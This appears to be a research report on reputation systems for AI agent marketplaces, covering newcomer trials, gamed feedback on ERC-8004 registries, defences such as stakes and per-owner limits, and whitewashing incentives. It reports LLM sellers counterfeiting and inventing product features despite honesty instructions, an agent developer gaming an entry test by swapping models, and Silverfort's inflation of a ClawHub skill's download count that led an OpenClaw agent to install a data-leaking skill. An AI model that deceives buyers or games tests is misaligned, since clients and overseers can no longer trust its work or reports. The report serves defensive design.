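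A marketplace can learn about newcomers by testing them itself, without involving clients. oDesk offered about 300 skills tests, typically with 40 multiple-choice questions to answer in 40 minutes. Pallais notes that such tests may miss a worker's dedication. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier studies in which small online credentials did little for novices and employers relied on job history instead.

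An entry test for agents can resemble the real job much more closely. The marketplace can give C 100 old invoices with known answers and run them at the same time, whereas Pallais had to hire in two waves because so many workers were hard to manage at once. The registry can also convert the result into a prior. Suppose it counts each test invoice as half a real job and starts newcomers at Beta(8,2). If C gets 95 of the 100 right, its estimate rises from 0.80 to 0.925, which puts it ahead of A's 0.895 before any client has risked hiring it. If C gets only 50 right, its estimate falls to 0.55.

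If computing and grading cost 50 cents an invoice, the test would cost $50, a sixth of the expected cost of the live trial. The developer could pay for the computing, and the marketplace would pay to replace the test material regularly and for permission to use clients' old invoices.

The developer can also cheat in ways that a human applicant can't. It can run an expensive model on the day of the test and a cheap one afterwards. It can enter 60 copies of an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time and list only the luckiest, which would typically score about 89 percent. A second test on new invoices would expose the lucky copy. The marketplace has to keep slipping test jobs into the agent's ordinary work to catch the switched model. The half weight is a guess until the marketplace has compared past test scores with how the same agents did later.

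### Badges, frozen ratings and reserved places

Changing what clients see is cheaper than paying for trials, but the evidence for it is more mixed. eBay once made its badge for good sellers harder to get, and *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023) studies the effects using data from hundreds of product categories. An earlier version, *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (2019), reports that more new sellers entered after the change, especially in markets where more existing sellers had lost the badge. This is probably because a newcomer without a badge looks less suspicious when many decent sellers also lack one.

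The same change also attracted bad sellers. Hui told the American Economic Association that a higher bar brings in more sellers of very high and, somewhat surprisingly, very low quality. Overall quality rose slightly, according to a 2018 version of the study, and some established sellers improved their service to keep the badge. A registry could copy the policy by reserving its "proven" label for fewer agents. The harm would fall mostly on agents that lose the label and on clients who hire one of the new bad agents.

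Vellodi (2026), in *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry*, considers the more drastic policy of publishing all reviews until a seller's rating reaches a threshold and then freezing it. In the model, sellers have fixed prices, limited capacity and either high or low quality. New sellers want reviews quickly, because only a high rating brings them customers. A fully booked seller wants no more reviews, since a better rating can't bring in more work and a worse one could drive away its customers. Popular sellers collect reviews fastest, so publishing every review gives each group the opposite of what it wants. Freezing ratings at a threshold is the best policy of the kind Vellodi examines. The prospect of a safe position attracts more sellers, so clients find it easier to get served.

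The drawback is that some bad sellers keep a good rating permanently. A rating in this model is the probability that the seller is high quality, so with a threshold of 80 percent, one protected seller in five would be bad. Vellodi also shows that if prices can adjust, publishing everything is best. In that version, the lowest-rated active sellers charge negative prices, as C would have to.

Agent registries should not copy the freeze. It helps by relieving a shortage of capacity, but agents that run in many copies may never face one. The model also assumes that a seller's quality never changes, whereas a developer can replace the AI model behind an agent the day after its rating freezes.

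Showing confidence beside the score, as Cairn does, takes almost no effort. It helps clients with thousands of jobs, who can use the information to run their own trials, but a client with a single job learns only that C is unknown, which is a reason to choose A.

How a service uses the confidence matters more. Two full-weight ratings would get C into Cairn's default recommendations, but Cairn discounts old evidence so fast that C would drop out after about two days. Even 20 trial jobs would keep it listed for only about twelve days. Platforms for human freelancers also favour established workers. Vellodi notes that Upwork gives contractors with better ratings more visibility through a "top-rated" badge and that Thumbtack uses ratings in its search ranking.

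A marketplace could counteract this by reserving a place in each result list for a newcomer. In 2005, Pandey and colleagues suggested randomly shuffling search results so that new web pages would be seen. Che and Hörner consider this a form of their hidden trials and warn that it must stay rare, or searchers will stop trusting the results. Position can matter a good deal. Kremer and colleagues cite industry figures in which the top-ranked hotel on TripAdvisor gets 11 percent more bookings than the second, even though hotels with similar ranks usually differ little.

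Suppose a marketplace has 200 newcomers and 1,000 searches a day, and clients pick the reserved place 2 percent of the time. That makes 20 trial jobs a day. If all 200 newcomers rotate through the place, each needs 200 days to collect 20 results. If the marketplace features ten at a time, the first ten finish after ten days and the last ten after 200. Featuring a few at a time is better because most newcomers finish sooner and none finishes later. Clients who hire from the reserved place get worse results on average, and the agent that would otherwise have had the place loses some business. If selectors read the records and skip unproven agents, the place produces no trials, and the marketplace has to go back to paying for them.

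### Bringing a record along

An agent that is new to one marketplace may have a long record on another. If A moves, the new marketplace can count its old results at reduced weight, much as a registry might after an update. The new marketplace must pay to check the record, and its clients bear the risk that the old jobs were easier than theirs. Records that other marketplaces can read make it easier for A to leave, so the old marketplace has little reason to issue them unless developers demand them.

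Portable records make marketplaces compete, but they don't help an agent that has never worked anywhere. They may hurt C, because agents that arrive with a history will rank above it. C would have to rely on someone else's reputation. On oDesk, newcomers could do this by paying a share of their earnings to join an agency, usually a group of workers led by an established worker. Research by Stanton and Thomas, which Pallais describes, found that agency members were much more likely to get a first job, and that the advantage disappeared once employers could see a worker's own ratings.

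An established developer or an auditor could vouch for C in the same way and take a share of its fees. Each oDesk profile showed the agency's average rating next to the worker's own, so an agency that admitted bad workers damaged its own reputation. A registry would likewise need to count C's failures against whoever vouched for it.

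## How are reputation scores gamed?

A marketplace operator who pays for C's trial jobs wants later clients to believe the results, but they have little reason to if a developer can add good results to a registry for less than good work costs. Most attacks on reputation fall into four groups, based on what they corrupt. The examples use the uniform prior, under which A scores 0.896, B 0.833 and C 0.50.

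| Attack | What it corrupts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False praise | Favourable reports | Eight invented successes lift C to 0.90, just ahead of A |
| False complaints | Unfavourable reports | Sixteen invented failures lower A to 0.830, just behind B |
| Collusion | The independence of reports | B and a partner hire each other, do the jobs well and say so |
| Betrayal | The link between past and future behaviour | A steals one large payment, and its score falls only to 0.892 |

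Agents can collude, or earn trust and then betray it, without anyone filing a false report, so checking reports for accuracy doesn't stop either tactic. An agent planning a betrayal can build a good record with less effort by accepting only easy jobs, then limit the damage to its reputation by returning under a new name.

### ERC-8004's three registries

The most detailed evidence of gaming comes from ERC-8004, the standard for listing agents on a blockchain. It has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a transferable token that points to a file with the agent's description and addresses. The Reputation Registry stores feedback as a number, two optional labels and sometimes a link to evidence. The Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, but it was not yet running on the blockchains in question.

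In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every identity and feedback entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
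| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback without proof of payment or a task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The Reputation Registry checks only that a reviewer isn't the agent's owner or operator, and an owner can get around this with a second wallet. Reviewers may attach a proof of payment or name the task, but almost none do. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. The others may have paid in another way or used a free service, so a missing payment doesn't prove that their feedback is false.

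Some of the feedback is hard to explain as coming from customers. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no registration file, so the registry had no address where clients could send them jobs. Scores were also nearly uncorrelated between two blockchains, with a correlation of 0.05 between the average scores of 159 agents that had feedback on both BSC and Base.

### What the flag means

A flag means that a reviewer's wallet got its first money from the same source as another reviewer's. A new wallet usually needs a little of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, and Xiong and colleagues traced who sent it. If one wallet funded a second, which then funded a third, the researchers grouped all three together. Groups could span several blockchains.

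A common funder suggests a common owner, but unrelated people can also have the same funder. A cryptocurrency exchange may send many customers their first coins from the same wallet, and a platform may pay its users' first fees. The study excludes smart contracts as funders, but its main text and appendices don't describe a similar exclusion for exchanges or other services. One platform account on Base registered 6,975 agent identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. If such a platform also gave its users money for fees, the flag would treat those users as one campaign.

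An appendix examines the behaviour of one group per blockchain, and all three groups look automated:

- On BSC, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all feedback there.
- On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers wrote 90 records about just three agents, and 89 percent of those records gave a score of 100.
- On Base, 80 wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards.

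The operator of the Base group funded its wallets through a smart contract, so the flag probably missed them. Because the flag can miss coordinated reviewers and mark innocent ones, the percentages are best read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt.

The few payment proofs don't show whether flagged reviewers were genuine customers. Reviewers on Base attached 770 proofs, and 92.6 percent came from flagged reviewers, the same rate as for feedback without any evidence. The study describes these proofs as unverified claims, but another of its appendices links 669 of them to real payments, nearly all through one shared escrow service. At least 612 of those 669 came from flagged reviewers. Either coordinated groups made real payments to support their reviews, or genuine customers were flagged because their wallets had a common funder.

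Coordinated feedback doesn't always raise agents' scores. When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged records, the scores of agents that still had other feedback fell by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, rose by a median of 9 on BSC and barely changed on Base. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers had rated 81 percent of the rated agents that offered a service, and removing their feedback lowered those agents' scores by a median of 15.9 points. That looks like false praise for agents that clients might hire. On Base, the pattern looks more like scripts that rated almost everything.

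If the flags are even roughly right, most rated agents on BSC and Base have no more usable evidence behind them than C. A selector there would then face a cold start with nearly every agent, including those with high scores.

### Why a plain average is fragile

ERC-8004 leaves scoring to whoever reads the feedback, but its built-in summary function returns a plain average. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and clients trust agents that reach a threshold t. If max is the top of the scale, an attacker needs this many top ratings to lift the agent to the threshold:

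n(t − m) / (max − t), rounded up

An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 needs 20 more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Each fake rating costs only the network fee, so all 20 would cost about 5 cents on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum.

Most agents have far fewer ratings. The average ranges from two per rated agent on Ethereum to about seven on BSC, and the median agent on each blockchain needs only one top rating to reach 90. The median cost of the attack is therefore one fee, which is $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base.

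Lowering a good score takes even fewer ratings. If the threshold is 90, a rating of 100 is 10 points above it and a rating of 0 is 90 points below, so one false 0 cancels nine false 100s. An agent with 20 ratings that average 95 falls below the threshold after two zeros.

These examples assume that ratings stay between 0 and 100, but the contract accepts numbers from −10^38 to 10^38. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero. Honest reviewers can distort the average too. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the label "review" apparently rated out of 5 and others out of 100, so a good score of 4 out of 5 counts almost the same as a zero. On Base, 732 records gave an agent's revenue in the rating field.

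Xiong and colleagues compare the attack's cost of $0.0027 with the median paid agent's income on Base, which was $0.70 in payments they could trace, or 259 times as much. The attack is cheap by this comparison, but it may not be profitable, because an attacker might gain much less from changing an agent's score than the agent earns.

### When honest raters lose their majority

Cairn, the reputation service described earlier, limits every rating to between 0 and 1 and pulls the scores of agents with short records towards one half. Chard and colleagues tested its scoring rule in simulations in which agents chose, used and rated each other. Each result is an average over 100 random repetitions.

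| Type of agent | Work | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always right | Truthful |
| Faulty | Right with a fixed probability | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | Zero for everyone |
| Colluder | Right only for its allies | 1 for allies, 0 for others |
| Camouflaged | Right at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

With only honest and faulty agents, the final scores differed from the agents' true accuracy by 0.017 on average. Slander did little harm until slanderers approached half of the population, when the system began to classify nearly all honest agents as bad. It also stopped catching colluders once they were the majority.

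A simplified calculation shows why the collapse is so sudden. Suppose everyone rates everyone equally often and records are long enough to ignore shrinkage.

| Attackers' share | Honest agent's score | Slanderer's score | Colluder's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

An honest agent's score equals the share of raters who are honest, so it falls gradually as dishonest raters increase. But if clients treat 0.5 as the line between good and bad, all honest agents fall below it at about the same time, once honest raters are a minority. A client that ranked agents instead would still pick an honest agent over a slanderer, because slanderers also give each other zeros. Ranking doesn't help against a majority of colluders, who rank highest because they praise each other.

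Cairn treats all raters alike, so its rule works only if honest participants supply most of the ratings. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 percent of the feedback. If most of them were dishonest, Cairn's rule would fail there.

The system caught 95 percent of the camouflaged agents before the simulation ended, and it caught the rest in longer runs. Forgetting old results helps catch these agents. Under Cairn's three-day half-life, an agent with steady work that begins to fail every job drops below 0.5 after about three days, or 60 failed jobs at 20 jobs a day, however long it had behaved well. Without forgetting, an agent with 200 successes could fail 200 jobs before its score fell to 0.5. But caught agents lost most of their work, and their scores drifted back towards 0.5 as their failures faded. They then got new jobs, failed them and had to be caught again.

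Counting failures is also a poor defence against an agent that does 200 small jobs honestly and then keeps one large payment. All the simulated jobs were equally important, so the 95 percent figure is weak evidence about this case.

### What AI sellers do in simulated markets

These simulated attackers followed fixed rules. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models cheat without being told to. The study used a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. In each of ten rounds, sellers chose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. They earned $4 for an honestly advertised high-quality item and $6 for a low-quality item sold as high quality. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller.

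Counterfeits averaged 45.8 of 357 sales over five runs, or about 13 percent. In a second version, sellers could stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A cheated buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake, turning the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. Counterfeits fell to 14 of 461.6 sales, or 3 percent.

The experiment is weak evidence that ratings fail to deter AI sellers, because ratings had no effect on sales. Buyers had more than enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so even a seller with terrible reviews sold out. Without stakes, cheating on every item would have been the most profitable strategy, so the surprising result may be how rarely the sellers cheated.

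Lei and colleagues also report that every seller intended to cheat in the final round, 63 percent would take a new identity to escape bad reviews, and 43 percent would exploit the early period before buyers could see any ratings. These figures come from hypothetical questions with two options, and the question about new identities included the premise that the seller had already committed fraud. The figures show which option GPT-4o picked when someone described the opportunity, but they don't measure how often it acted that way in the market.

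Stakes also didn't help in every test. When Lei and colleagues let sellers talk to each other and told them that competitors were cutting prices, counterfeits averaged 8.0 per run with stakes and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), AI sellers under competitive pressure invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings, depending on the model, despite instructions to be honest. They invented fewer when lying reduced their sales, but only if they were reminded after each drop in their reputation score to reconsider what might have caused it. Explaining the reputation rule in the prompt didn't have the same effect. A reputation penalty may therefore do little to deter an AI agent that doesn't connect lost sales with its own lies.

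A single agent can also pose as several sellers. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates an agent that gives each of its seller identities a differently worded description of the same fraudulent offer. A registry that looks for copied text would have trouble linking these identities.

### The top skill on ClawHub

ClawHub, a real marketplace, had a simpler weakness in 2026. It is a public registry of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install to give the OpenClaw agent new abilities, and it ranked them partly by downloads. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the security company's researchers bypassed the checks that normally prevented downloads from being counted twice. They published a skill for managing email and calendars, raised its download counter by thousands and reached first place in its category.

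Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. It sent users' names and network domains to the researchers, though a criminal could have collected far more. When the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for the task, it picked theirs and gave the high score as its reason. ClawHub fixed the flaw within a day of the researchers' report in March. Silverfort sells security products, so it has an interest in publicising such cases, but its account includes the technical cause and the date of the report.

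Fake downloads have led to real ones without any user having to lie. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) lists ranking manipulation as a separate attack class because people and automated installers both favour skills near the top of the rankings. Even accurate download counts would be a poor guide to safety, since *SkillProbe* (2026) found that popular skills on ClawHub were not reliably more secure than others.

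### Defences and what they cost newcomers

Each defence below raises the cost of some attacks, and most of them also make it harder for a newcomer to build a record.

| Defence | What it hinders | What can still get through | Cost to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median instead of average | A few extreme ratings | Fakes that outnumber honest ratings | Little, though short records are easy to outvote |
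| Cap per reviewer or principal | Repeated reports, many accounts with one owner | Accounts that look unrelated | Early clients may count as one |
| Proof of interaction | Praise and complaints about invented jobs | Real jobs between allies | Free trials may leave no proof |
| Weight tied to payment | Large numbers of cheap fake clients | Attackers who expect a large gain | Small first jobs count for little |
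| Deposit | Many identities, proven cheating | Attackers willing to lose it | Money up front |

An attacker has to supply about half the ratings to control a median. That protects the agent with 1,552 ratings but not the average rated agent on Base, which has about four. When results are recorded only as success or failure, a median also can't distinguish between agents that succeed more than half the time. A, B and an agent that succeeds 55 percent of the time would all have a median of "success". A registry of such results should keep the average and limit how much each reviewer can affect it.

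One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. A limit on ratings per reviewer would stop this and do little harm to an honest newcomer, unless the newcomer has only one large client. But an attacker can open more accounts, so Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal, identified by a verified identity or a common source of funds. They would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to the owner's whole funding group. If C's first ten clients all got their first coins from the same exchange, a limit of one report per funder would reduce ten good reports to one, and C's score would be 0.67 instead of 0.92. Using verified identities avoids this mistake but requires clients to prove who they are.

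A registry could require proof of interaction, accepting feedback only after confirming that the reviewer had paid the agent's wallet. This would rule out invented customers, but two allies could still pay each other and lose only the fees. It would also exclude feedback from most of the free trials that help C get started, unless the marketplace certified them separately.

Under an earlier draft of ERC-8004 on Ethereum's standards site, clients could leave feedback only if the agent authorised them, normally when it accepted the job. This would stop strangers from filing false complaints, but would also let an agent withhold permission from clients it expected to be critical. According to the draft, fake identities could still inflate scores. The deployed version doesn't require the agent's permission.

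**Payment.** *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) bases the score on who has paid whom. Suppose a client has paid a translation service $10, and another customer has paid the same service $6 and agent C $4. In the simplest version of Anduin, C's score for the client is 4, the smallest of these three payments. To get the same score for its own agent, an attacker would have to pay the translation service $4 and couldn't get it back. Without a payment to the service, payments among the attacker's own accounts add nothing to the score.

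Ramji and colleagues tested Anduin on 66 million x402 payments. Their best version's top-ranked provider was the one the buyer chose next for 23.6 percent of buyers, compared with 3.7 percent for a ranking by number of customers. In simulated attacks, manipulating the scores cost 20 percent of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 percent for a standard method that recommends what similar customers use. But the average buyer had spent only about $37, and a fifth of that, about $7.50, won't deter anyone who hopes to steal more. The test also measured only which providers buyers chose, not whether they did good work.

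Anduin leaves C unrated until one of C's customers has also paid a service that the searching client uses. Customers who are themselves new therefore do little to improve C's reputation, much as under EigenTrust and TraceRank.

*AGNT2* (2026), a design for agent marketplaces on a blockchain, requires a deposit for every identity, so an attacker with 100 fake clients has to tie up 100 deposits. It also gives more weight to the variety of an agent's clients than to the number of jobs, and freezes an agent's reputation for review if its work is spread unusually evenly among its clients. An honest newcomer that has done one job for each of five clients also has perfectly evenly spread work, so this check should wait until an agent has a longer record.

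**Tolerance for complaints.** Satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake, so a score that falls with every complaint punishes honest sellers. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise only complaints that exceed the normal error rate by more than a small margin. In their simulations, this spared honest sellers while reducing the sales of dishonest ones. Suppose 5 percent of satisfied clients complain by mistake and the limit is 7.5 percent. An honest agent with 200 jobs has less than a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit. An honest agent with ten jobs exceeds it after a single complaint, which has a 40 percent chance of happening. The limit should therefore be looser for short records. A rival can still file enough false complaints to exceed it, so the registry also needs proof that complainants were clients.

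Filtering the reports does not help against betrayal, because the agent's earlier good results are real. The spending caps described earlier limit how much the agent can steal, and a deposit larger than that amount makes a proven theft unprofitable. Both measures are harder on C than on A, because C has no record and its developer may have little money.

A registry should always limit the range of ratings and the number of reports per reviewer, because these rules place almost no burden on honest newcomers. The stricter defences should depend on how much a client could lose. If the task is drafting an email, a few unproven reports, given low weight, may be enough to give C a chance. Before letting an agent make large payments, a client should require proof that the agent's past jobs were real and a deposit large enough to cover a theft.

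## Can newcomers be helped without rewarding agents that shed a bad record?

If C had botched sixty invoices under another name, its old identity would score 0.11 under a Beta(8,2) prior, while its new one would score 0.80. If a registry can't tell real newcomers from offenders who start again under a new name, any help it gives newcomers also goes to those offenders.

Suppose each new identity gets m trial jobs, its owner makes a profit of w on each, and an identity costs c to create. Creating identities just to collect the trial jobs pays whenever

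m × w > c

With 20 trial jobs per identity, a profit of $1.50 on each job and an identity cost c of ten cents, an owner earns $29.90 from every new identity, however bad the work is. Raising c above $30 would make this unprofitable, but honest newcomers would have to pay that much too.

Offenders that return under new identities also lower the starting estimate for honest newcomers. If honest newcomers succeed 80 percent of the time, but a quarter of new identities belong to returning offenders that succeed 20 percent of the time, an accurate starting estimate for a new identity is 65 percent.

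How much a new name helps an agent depends on why its old record was bad. An agent that is poor at its work will probably fail the next entry test too, but a competent agent that stole will pass, because tests of ability don't measure honesty.

### Why newcomers pay dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies how much cooperation can survive when anyone can change names freely. In each round of its game, players meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. Each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

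If names are permanent, players can cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. A player who cheats then gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in the next, and so ends up worse off. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment. The players could instead agree to all stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but in a large population somebody soon cheats by mistake or out of malice, and cooperation ends for everyone.

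In one arrangement that survives mistakes, newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them as a form of dues. Being cheated turns a newcomer's gain of 1 into a loss of 1, so if few players leave each round, cheating newcomers about half the time is enough to cancel the profit from cheating and starting again as a newcomer. If 10 percent leave each round, newcomers must be cheated about 58 percent of the time, and the population loses about 5 percent of what full cooperation would have produced.

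Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, as long as fewer than 30 percent of players leave each round. Established players must do enough better than newcomers that players don't gain by cheating and starting again. Letting established players take something from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create this gap, because the established players gain part of what the newcomers lose. Limiting newcomers to small deals wastes more because nobody gains what they miss.

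For AI agents, the closest equivalent to dues is trial work that earns the developer nothing. Then w is zero, and nobody profits from collecting trial jobs. The newcomer still gains a record, which is valuable only to an agent that stays to use it. The marketplace can compensate clients for failed trials without paying the developer, provided the client and the developer aren't secretly the same party.

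Unpaid trials don't stop a thief who is willing to complete them for another chance to steal. The theorem also assumes that every player is equally able, so it leaves out the harm done when dues keep out an agent that would have been better than A.

### Copies of the same agent

An owner with no bad record to escape can also exploit support for newcomers. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) explains that market designs traditionally make their guarantees to each identity, an approach that fails when one principal controls many. The exploration rules that keep newcomers under consideration have the same weakness.

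Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, prove that under UCB1 an owner can always gain by registering more copies of its agents, whatever other owners do and even without knowing how good its agents are. UCB1 gives each listing its own exploration bonus, so every copy gets its own trials. In the earlier example, the weak newcomer got about 95 of the first 10,000 jobs. Fifty copies of it would together get about 4,400.

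Their remedy, Hierarchical UCB, first picks the owner with the highest score under UCB1's formula, counting all the jobs that the owner's agents have done, and then uses the same kind of formula to choose among that owner's agents. Fifty copies therefore share one exploration allowance and would together get about 95 jobs instead of 4,400. In simulations with five owners, the owner of the worst agent earned almost in proportion to its number of copies under UCB1 but gained nothing from copying under Hierarchical UCB.

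Some owners may make copies anyway. When most owners in a simulation registered hundreds or thousands of copies, Hierarchical UCB had trouble finding the best owner's best agent, and its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of jobs. A more robust version tests only a random sample of each owner's listings and gives each owner more trials. It handled the copies, but when no owner makes copies, its regret grows faster than the original's.

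*Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi, 2023) shows that Hierarchical UCB can still reward copying when a developer doesn't know which of its own agents is best. Suppose a developer has two agents, and each is equally likely to be perfect or useless. If only one is perfect and the developer copies one at random, either two of its three listings are perfect or only one is. Under UCB, the gain from copying the perfect agent can outweigh the loss from copying the useless one. Shin and colleagues remove this incentive by giving every listing a fixed number of trials, picking the best developer, and then testing that developer's agents from scratch. The drawback is that an agent that fails its first ten trials still gets the rest.

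If a selector kept an owner's count after the owner withdrew an agent, Hierarchical UCB would also weaken whitewashing, because a replacement agent wouldn't bring a new allowance. But an owner that replaced a bad agent with a good one would still have the old failures in its average. All these rules require the selector to know which listings have the same owner. Shin and colleagues assume that registering an owner requires real identification, such as a social security number or a bank account.

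### Stealing once or working honestly

Gatta and colleagues' model of reputation as capital describes an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The *level* measures how good the agent's ratings are, and the *maturity* measures how much recent evidence supports them. Clients entrust the agent with more money as either number rises, and a rise in one has more effect when the other is high. In the paper's numerical examples, the volume of business is the square root of the product of level and maturity. An agent with a level of 1 and a maturity of 0.04 therefore gets a fifth of the business it would get with a maturity of 1.

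The fee for honest work and the amount the agent can steal are both shares of this volume, so both grow with its reputation.

Suppose clients entrust the agent with $100 per period. Its fee is 5 percent, it could steal 30 percent, and starting again would cost it $10. It must also put down a stake, a fraction k of the volume, which it loses if it steals. Tying up this money costs 2 percent of the stake per period. Ignoring the future and the cost of doing the work, theft brings in

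30 − 100k − 10

dollars and honest work brings in

5 − 2k

The two are equal when k is 15/98, or about 0.15, so a stake of just over $15 removes the profit from stealing. The general formula is

k = (θ − f − R/v) / (1 − a)

where θ is the share the agent can steal, f is the fee, R is the cost of starting again, v is the volume and a is the cost of tying up a dollar for one period.

At a volume of $40 or less, the agent needs no stake, because the $10 cost of starting again is enough to deter theft. At $1,000, the stake rises to 24.5 percent. A marketplace could therefore let newcomers handle small amounts without a stake, but if starting again were free, even the smallest jobs would require a stake of about 25.5 percent. The formula also assumes that the agent loses its stake after every theft. If clients could prove only half of all thefts, the stake would have to be about 31 percent, slightly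 more than the agent could steal.

### What the future changes

An agent whose owner cares about later periods has more to lose by stealing. Suppose the owner values a dollar in the next period at 95 cents today. A fee of $5 in every period is then worth $100 today, more than the $30 from one theft. The agent will stay honest without any stake unless a new identity would quickly get plenty of work.

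The model assumes that no client hires an agent without a history, so it gives new identities a little maturity to let them enter. A programme for newcomers raises this starting point. For the agent with $100 of business, the table shows the total value of stealing immediately, then doing whatever pays best under a new identity. The values come from Gatta and colleagues' formulas for reputations that change very slowly.

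| Work a new identity gets per period | Value of stealing, no stake | Value of stealing, 15.3 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $21 | $6 |
| $10 | $30 | $14 |
| $40 | $58 | $40 |
| $60 | $172 | $58 |
| **Honest work, for comparison** | **$100** | **$94** |

Without a stake, once a new identity gets about $47 of work per period, an agent earns the most by repeatedly stealing and taking a new name. This threshold would be lower if new identities could rebuild their reputations quickly. A marketplace can therefore give newcomers some work without making theft worthwhile, but far less than it gives established agents.

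The one-period formula gives exactly the right stake if a new identity would get as much work as the old one, because the agent's future is then the same whether it keeps its old identity or takes a new one. If a new identity would get less work, a smaller stake is enough.

Impatient owners are more dangerous. Without a stake, a better reputation makes an agent less inclined to steal only if its future fees are worth more than what it could steal once. With a 5 percent fee and a 30 percent extractable share, the owner must value a dollar next period at more than 83 cents today. Below that, a better reputation makes theft more tempting, so a developer that plans to close next month may do the most damage with its best-rated agent.

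Stakes have drawbacks too. A thief loses each dollar of stake once, while an honest agent pays two cents per period to keep that dollar tied up, or 40 cents in total in this example. If tying up a dollar cost more than five cents per period, the honest agent would lose more than the thief, and a larger stake would make theft more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. In Gatta and colleagues' slow-changing case, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a thief, as long as the fee exceeds the cost of the stake.

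A larger stake can also lower the quality of honest work. It makes extra business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to spend money improving its ratings. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents theft.

If a thief keeps its name and loses only part of its score, it still has its long history, so stealing is generally more attractive than if it had to start from nothing. A registry should therefore strip a proven thief of its old record, but it can't force the owner to start from nothing if the owner has another established identity ready.

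These results come from a model that assumes an agent calculates perfectly and uses no data from real markets. They don't show whether AI sellers respond to such incentives at all.

### Does reputation make AI sellers honest?

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets that work like car repair, where sellers know what the customer needs and customers don't. Four sellers and four buyers, all running on OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 model, traded for 16 rounds. A cheap repair fixed only small problems and an expensive one fixed everything. Sellers could do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one. Buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before in some markets, while in others the sellers' names changed every round.

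The table shows how often a serious problem got only the cheap repair. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with nearly the same rules.

| Sellers | Buyers can't recognise sellers | Buyers can recognise sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
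| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

One sentence about the seller's goal made far more difference than reputation did. Reputation had mixed effects on buyers' combined income. Being able to recognise sellers raised it from $103 to $184 when the sellers had no stated goal, but lowered it from $160 to $55 when they were selfish. The buyers mostly looked for low prices and kept hiring sellers that had cheated them, so sellers lost little by cheating.

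The experiment is weak evidence about public registries because each buyer knew only its own history with a seller. Everyone also knew that trading would end after 16 rounds, which in theory removes the reason to protect a reputation.

In Yang and colleagues' market, sellers lied less only if a warning followed each drop in their score. A neutral reminder sent at the same moments had almost no effect. When sellers kept the warning in memory, the share of added features that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for two open-weight models, and by 17 and 34 points for two small commercial ones. Sellers that didn't keep it in memory went back to lying once their scores recovered.

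When the prompt only explained the penalty, sellers talked about correcting themselves, but about half of the claims they added were still false. With the warning, 6 to 31 percent were false.

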